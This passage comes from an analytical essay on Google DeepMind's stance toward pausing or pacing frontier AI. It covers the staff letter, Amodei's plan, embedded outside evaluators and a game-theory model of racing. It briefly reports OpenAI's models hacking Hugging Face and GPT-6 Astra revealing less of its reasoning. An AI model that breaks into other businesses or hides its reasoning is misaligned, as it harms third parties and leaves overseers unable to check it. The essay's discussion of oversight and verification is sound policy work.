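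On the third day of the hunger strike, Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join Trazzi, Dazed reported. Trazzi later stopped on medical advice and Sheremet continued, according to Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*.

No reply from Hassabis is known. He could have made the promise at very little risk to DeepMind, since it would have bound the company only once every major rival had agreed. For the same reason, the promise would have achieved little by itself. The other companies were very unlikely to agree unless their governments made them, so Trazzi might have done better to ask Hassabis to lobby for a government-enforced halt.

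### What the two men have said

Four months later, Emily Chang asked Hassabis at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said, "I think so," which was close to what Trazzi had wanted from him.

But he then added a much harder condition, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Trazzi's pledge would have taken effect once a handful of companies had signed up, but Hassabis also wanted China to take part, and he admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He had also said only that he would advocate a pause, which is weaker than promising that DeepMind would stop.

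Hassabis sets an easier condition in his July essay. He says the American standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary", and he doesn't say that every country would have to agree first. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes this as a call for a potential mandated pause. That goes a little further than the essay, since a body can coordinate a slowdown without the power to order one.

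Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop superintelligence development, complained that Hassabis would have the body evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are" (quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). The complaint is a little unfair, because the body would eventually keep models that failed its tests off the American market. But Soares has a point about the slowdown, since the essay doesn't say how bad the results would have to be to trigger one.

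Then on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes three steps in his plan. First, outside evaluators would get the same sort of access to a laboratory as its employees. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, an international agreement would extend the limits to other countries, including authoritarian ones. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

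Hassabis replied on X the same day, saying that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details "need working through". He added that this was also why he had proposed a standards body, according to the full post in the Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Four days later Legg called the plan "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to CNA. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) adds that he thought the industry must not let AI's abilities outrun its safety measures, and that people still needed to discuss seriously how to carry out the plan.

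Both reports of Legg's interview describe the plan as slowing the *release* of frontier models, whereas Amodei had written about slowing improvements in their capabilities. A laboratory that released models more slowly could still train them just as fast and use each one privately to help build the next. If Legg endorsed only slower releases, he endorsed much less than Amodei had asked for.

Neither man said what Google would do differently. Eighteen days after Hassabis's post, Google announced the first of its four Gemini 4 models.

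### What Google has agreed to

Google as a company had already had a chance to support pacing. On 28 July, employees of the frontier laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may soon automate their own research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, said that coordinating a change of pace would be hard and needed preparation, so it was obviously good to have the option.

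*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted on a code-sharing site, is a copy of the list of signatories from the first day. It includes 1,134 people, 191 of them from Google. The Google signatories include Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer. The list starts with the best-known people, and neither Hassabis nor Legg is among them.

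According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Google did not endorse it, but told Bloomberg, "We are committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind and had suggested a coordinated slowdown in an essay two weeks earlier. In her comment on the letter, Google researcher Stephanie Chan named him as a leader who supported the ability to slow down.

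Google may have worried about antitrust law. American judges have ruled that it illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising market, so its lawyers have good reason to avoid anything that looks like rivals agreeing to produce less. After Amodei's essay, Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace. But the staff letter only asked the government to act, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it despite the legal risk.

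Mowshowitz quotes a rough count in which 1.9% of Google DeepMind staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and some of Google's signatories probably work outside the laboratory, but the fivefold gap with Anthropic is still large. This may be partly because people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed, as Amodei had.

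The contrast is sharper on outside evaluators, because a company can give them access without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers received laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information from its reports, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but it can't block publication. METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

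Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish a finding based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

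Google has accepted a weaker form of outside evaluation. It signed the White House accord and let outsiders test Gemini 4 Argon. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial in cryptographically secure computing environments. "Double-blind" presumably means the testers don't show Google their questions and Google doesn't show them the model. That would be a good way to run the hidden tests Hassabis wants. But testers who can't look inside the model or talk to the people training it can't tell whether Google has slowed down.

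Hassabis publicly praised Amodei's three-step plan, but Google does not appear to have promised anyone employee-level access, the one step it could take alone. An AFP report in The Standard, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, mentions OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that responded to Amodei's proposal, but not Google.

### Is it useless to slow down alone?

A simple game can test Hassabis's claim that it is no use for one company or country to pause. Two laboratories each choose to slow down or race. Each number is the value of an outcome to the laboratory that is choosing, taking into account its profits and the risk of a disaster that would harm it too.

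| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory slows | 4 | 0 |
| The laboratory races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the rival slows with probability *p*, a laboratory that slows can expect 4*p*. Suppose first that racing alone pays 3, because winning is worth less than the safety that both would gain by slowing. A laboratory that races can then expect

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*,

and slowing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 2/3. Both laboratories would like to slow down, and only doubt about the other holds them back.

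If racing alone is worth 5, a laboratory that races can expect 2 + 3*p*. Slowing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both laboratories race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both slowing.

At Davos, Hassabis suggested he would pause if everyone else did, which implies that he prefers pausing together to racing ahead alone. But at Stanford in June he called the situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the others pause. He may have meant that he would keep an agreement to slow down but his rivals would be tempted to break it, though each of them may think the same about him.

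The value of racing alone also determines whether slowing alone is useless. Suppose one laboratory slows down first and the other can see that it has. If racing alone is worth 3, the second laboratory slows down too, because slowing together is worth 4. If racing alone is worth 5, the second laboratory races and the first gets nothing. Hassabis's claim is therefore right if the temptation to race is strong enough, but wrong if the temptation is moderate and laboratories can see what their rivals are doing.

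At the moment, AI companies mostly can't tell whether a rival has slowed down. A company that halved the computing power it used for training would look much the same from outside until its next model was late. Even then, rivals might conclude that the model had gone wrong, as Gemini 3.5 Pro had, and see no reason to slow down themselves.

Verification would change this. If racing alone is worth 3, evaluators would only need to tell each laboratory truthfully that the other had slowed, because each would then do better by slowing too. If it is worth 5, somebody also has to penalise racing. A penalty of more than 1 brings the value of racing alone below the 4 that each laboratory gets when both slow, so two laboratories that have already slowed will stay that way. Two that are already racing will carry on until the penalty is more than 2, because until then racing against a racing rival is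 still worth more than the 0 they would get by slowing alone. Above 2, slowing is the better choice whatever the other laboratory does.

Evaluators also matter because a penalty works only if someone detects the racing. If they catch it half the time, the fine has to be 4 for the average penalty to be 2. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that laboratories want neutral guidance backed by governments, which could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules. Verification would help if the payoff from racing alone is 3, but laboratories would also need enforceable rules if it is 5.

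Testing finished models is not enough for this job, because a laboratory could pass every test on its public models while privately training a much larger model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. This conclusion is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it hopes to be paid or invited to do such work.

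The evaluators have to be trustworthy too. If a rival doubts them, it won't slow down just because they report that Anthropic has. The Standard reported that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for some of its evaluations, although it says that pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the former White House adviser David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

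With more than two laboratories, each needs more trust in the others. Suppose there are five, racing alone pays 3, and a single racer is enough to ruin the slowdown for everyone. If a laboratory thinks that each of its four rivals is 90% likely to slow, independently of the rest, the chance that they all will is

0.9^4 ≈ 66%,

which is just under the two thirds it needs. So Hassabis could trust every one of his rivals a great deal and still decide to race.

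But requiring the whole world to agree is too strict, because an agreement needs to include only those who could take the lead while the others slow down. A comment in Mowshowitz's article on the staff letter suggests the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Even without China, American laboratories could use whatever lead they have to slow down. If their nearest outside competitor is six months behind, they can delay together for three months and still be ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests the lead may be small, but even a small lead allows a short delay.

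A short delay may also be worth more than it was in 2023, if safety researchers now achieve more in a month. Mowshowitz quotes someone who once thought slowing down was pointless but was struck by how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers. That person thought six more months might decide how things turn out.

A company can benefit from slowing down even if its competitors don't. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI switched off the unreleased model involved, and Mowshowitz reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with the problem. It didn't wait for Google to do the same. A company whose agents break into other businesses has its own good reasons to stop and fix them.

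### Staying in the race to influence it

The game may explain why a company wouldn't stop alone, but not why someone who fears AGI should start building it. People in the field usually answer that AGI will come anyway, and that careful people can influence rivals and governments only if they are at the front. Hassabis and Manyika made a national version of this argument in 2025, when they defended Google's new weapons policy by saying democracies should lead in AI.

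In a numerical example of the argument, four laboratories are equally likely to build AGI first. One is careful, and its AGI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 15% for each of the others. The overall risk is 12.5%. If the careful laboratory closes, the risk rises to 15%, so it should stay open.

However, the careful laboratory also adds a competitor. Suppose its presence makes every laboratory, including itself, rush enough to add three percentage points to the risk. The overall risk is then 15.5%, and the careful laboratory would have done more good by closing. The case for staying depends on whether a laboratory's influence on the others outweighs the extra rushing it causes.

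Some of the evidence favours staying. Hassabis got a hearing for his standards body from the Trump administration and rival chief executives, and it surely helped that he ran the laboratory behind Gemini. A professor with the same proposal would not have been taken as seriously. Amodei's decision to let in evaluators put pressure on OpenAI, which almost immediately promised to do the same. People who build frontier models can also spot problems that others might miss. According to 凤凰网, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's essay for the DeepMind Institute criticised a "worrying downward trend" in how much of its reasoning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help.

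The history of the field is less encouraging. DeepMind's founders cared about safety from the start. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to control AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Each group could argue that a more careful laboratory at the front would make AGI safer, but the three ended up racing one another. Each new laboratory gave the others another reason to hurry, though the world might be in more danger if less careful people had taken their place.

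Careful people also need influence within their own company. Alex Turner tried to use his against Google's agreement with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls making his case over lunch to Jeff Dean, who had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He also recalls drawing up a framework, which he says was never evaluated. Google signed the agreement anyway, and according to Turner, Hassabis insisted afterwards that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

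This is one person's account of one decision, which was about military work rather than the pace of AGI. Safety researchers also have some influence that outsiders don't see, such as when they quietly delay a release. But the decision was a fairly good test of influence from inside, because Turner had access to senior people and the support of hundreds of colleagues. Google would also give up far more by slowing down than the contract was worth.

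Other researchers have found a way to influence AI labs without helping to build AGI. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind and signed the July letter, had both left by September. Chughtai was extremely worried about where AI was heading and planned to help more people work on reducing the risk of catastrophe. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*, Engels turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and joined METR. About a month later, METR had people inside Anthropic who could publish what they found.

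METR has that access only because a frontier company agreed to provide it. That is a reason for some careful people to stay at frontier companies, provided that they use their position. If a laboratory never gives anything up to be careful, its models are probably no safer than its rivals' and it has only added another competitor.

### What a conditional promise costs

The journalist Robert Wright noticed that safety advocates gave Hassabis an "online ovation" for his answer at Davos. Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to be willing to slow down any time soon.

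The expected cost of a conditional promise to pause is roughly the chance that the condition will be met multiplied by the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause would cost Google $20 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the whole world will agree to one, the expected cost is $200 million, or about nine hours of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. If Google promised to pause once three other American laboratories had agreed, and the chance of that was 20%, the expected cost would be $4 billion. A promise is therefore weaker evidence of how much Google is willing to give up when its condition is harder to meet.

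Non-binding promises to slow down can still be useful. If the payoff for racing alone is 3, every laboratory wants to slow down but none trusts the others to, and a public statement might raise each laboratory's estimate of *p*. If the payoff is 5, a laboratory that intends to race also has good reason to promise to slow down, so its rivals should ignore the promise.

Wright's charge was fairer in January than it is now, because Hassabis's rivals have become more willing. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly supported slowing down in some form, though none had agreed to a full pause and China had not joined. If Hassabis was mainly waiting for other companies, he could now ask them to agree on a date and a way to check compliance. Publicly, he has only praised the direction of Amodei's plan and reminded people of his own.

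Some people doubt that companies should make these decisions at all. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, said voluntary testing before release "was right for 2023" but is no longer enough, according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen*. The American senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and compared pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Both could fairly ask why the public, which is exposed to the risk, should have to wait for laboratories to trust each other.

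As an adviser, Hassabis also can't commit Google to a pause. Manyika told the Financial Times in September that the only race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right, 凤凰网 reported. That aim conflicts with Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero", which is to stay at the frontier, whenever getting the technology right takes longer than a rival is willing to wait.

### Steps Google could take alone

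Google doesn't need anyone's agreement to be more careful, and antitrust law doesn't normally stop a company from delaying its own product. It could take any of these steps, each of which would cost it something:

1. Give outside evaluators employee-level access and let them publish without Google's permission. They would see trade secrets and sometimes embarrass the company.
2. Give outside testers each new frontier model for a full 30 days before release. Rivals could use that month to win customers.
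3. Remove the rule that lets Google accept weaker protections when its rivals' protections are weak. It might then have to withhold a model while a competitor sold something just as dangerous.
4. Name a measurable level of automation in its AI research at which it would stop training larger models until outside reviewers had accepted its safety case. This could cost Google its place at the frontier.
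5. Promise in writing to slow down if a short list of named companies does so, with a deadline and an agreed evaluator.

Letting in outside evaluators is the best first step. Anthropic has shown that a company can do this and remain a leading AI developer, and Google's rivals can't respond to a slowdown unless they can see it. Outside evaluation would also give Google a reliable way to check whether its own managers are following the framework.

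Stopping at a set level of automation would do the most to control recursive self-improvement, but it is also the step for which Hassabis's worry about acting alone is most reasonable. If Google stopped for a year and nobody followed, it might lose its lead and its influence over whoever overtook it. A fixed pause of, say, two months would limit that loss. Google would learn whether its rivals responded, and it could use the time to check work its AI agents had done faster than people could review it.

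The written promise is close to what Trazzi asked for in 2025. It would need Pichai's signature, and it would be more useful than the answer at Davos because the other companies would know exactly what they had to do to make Google keep it.
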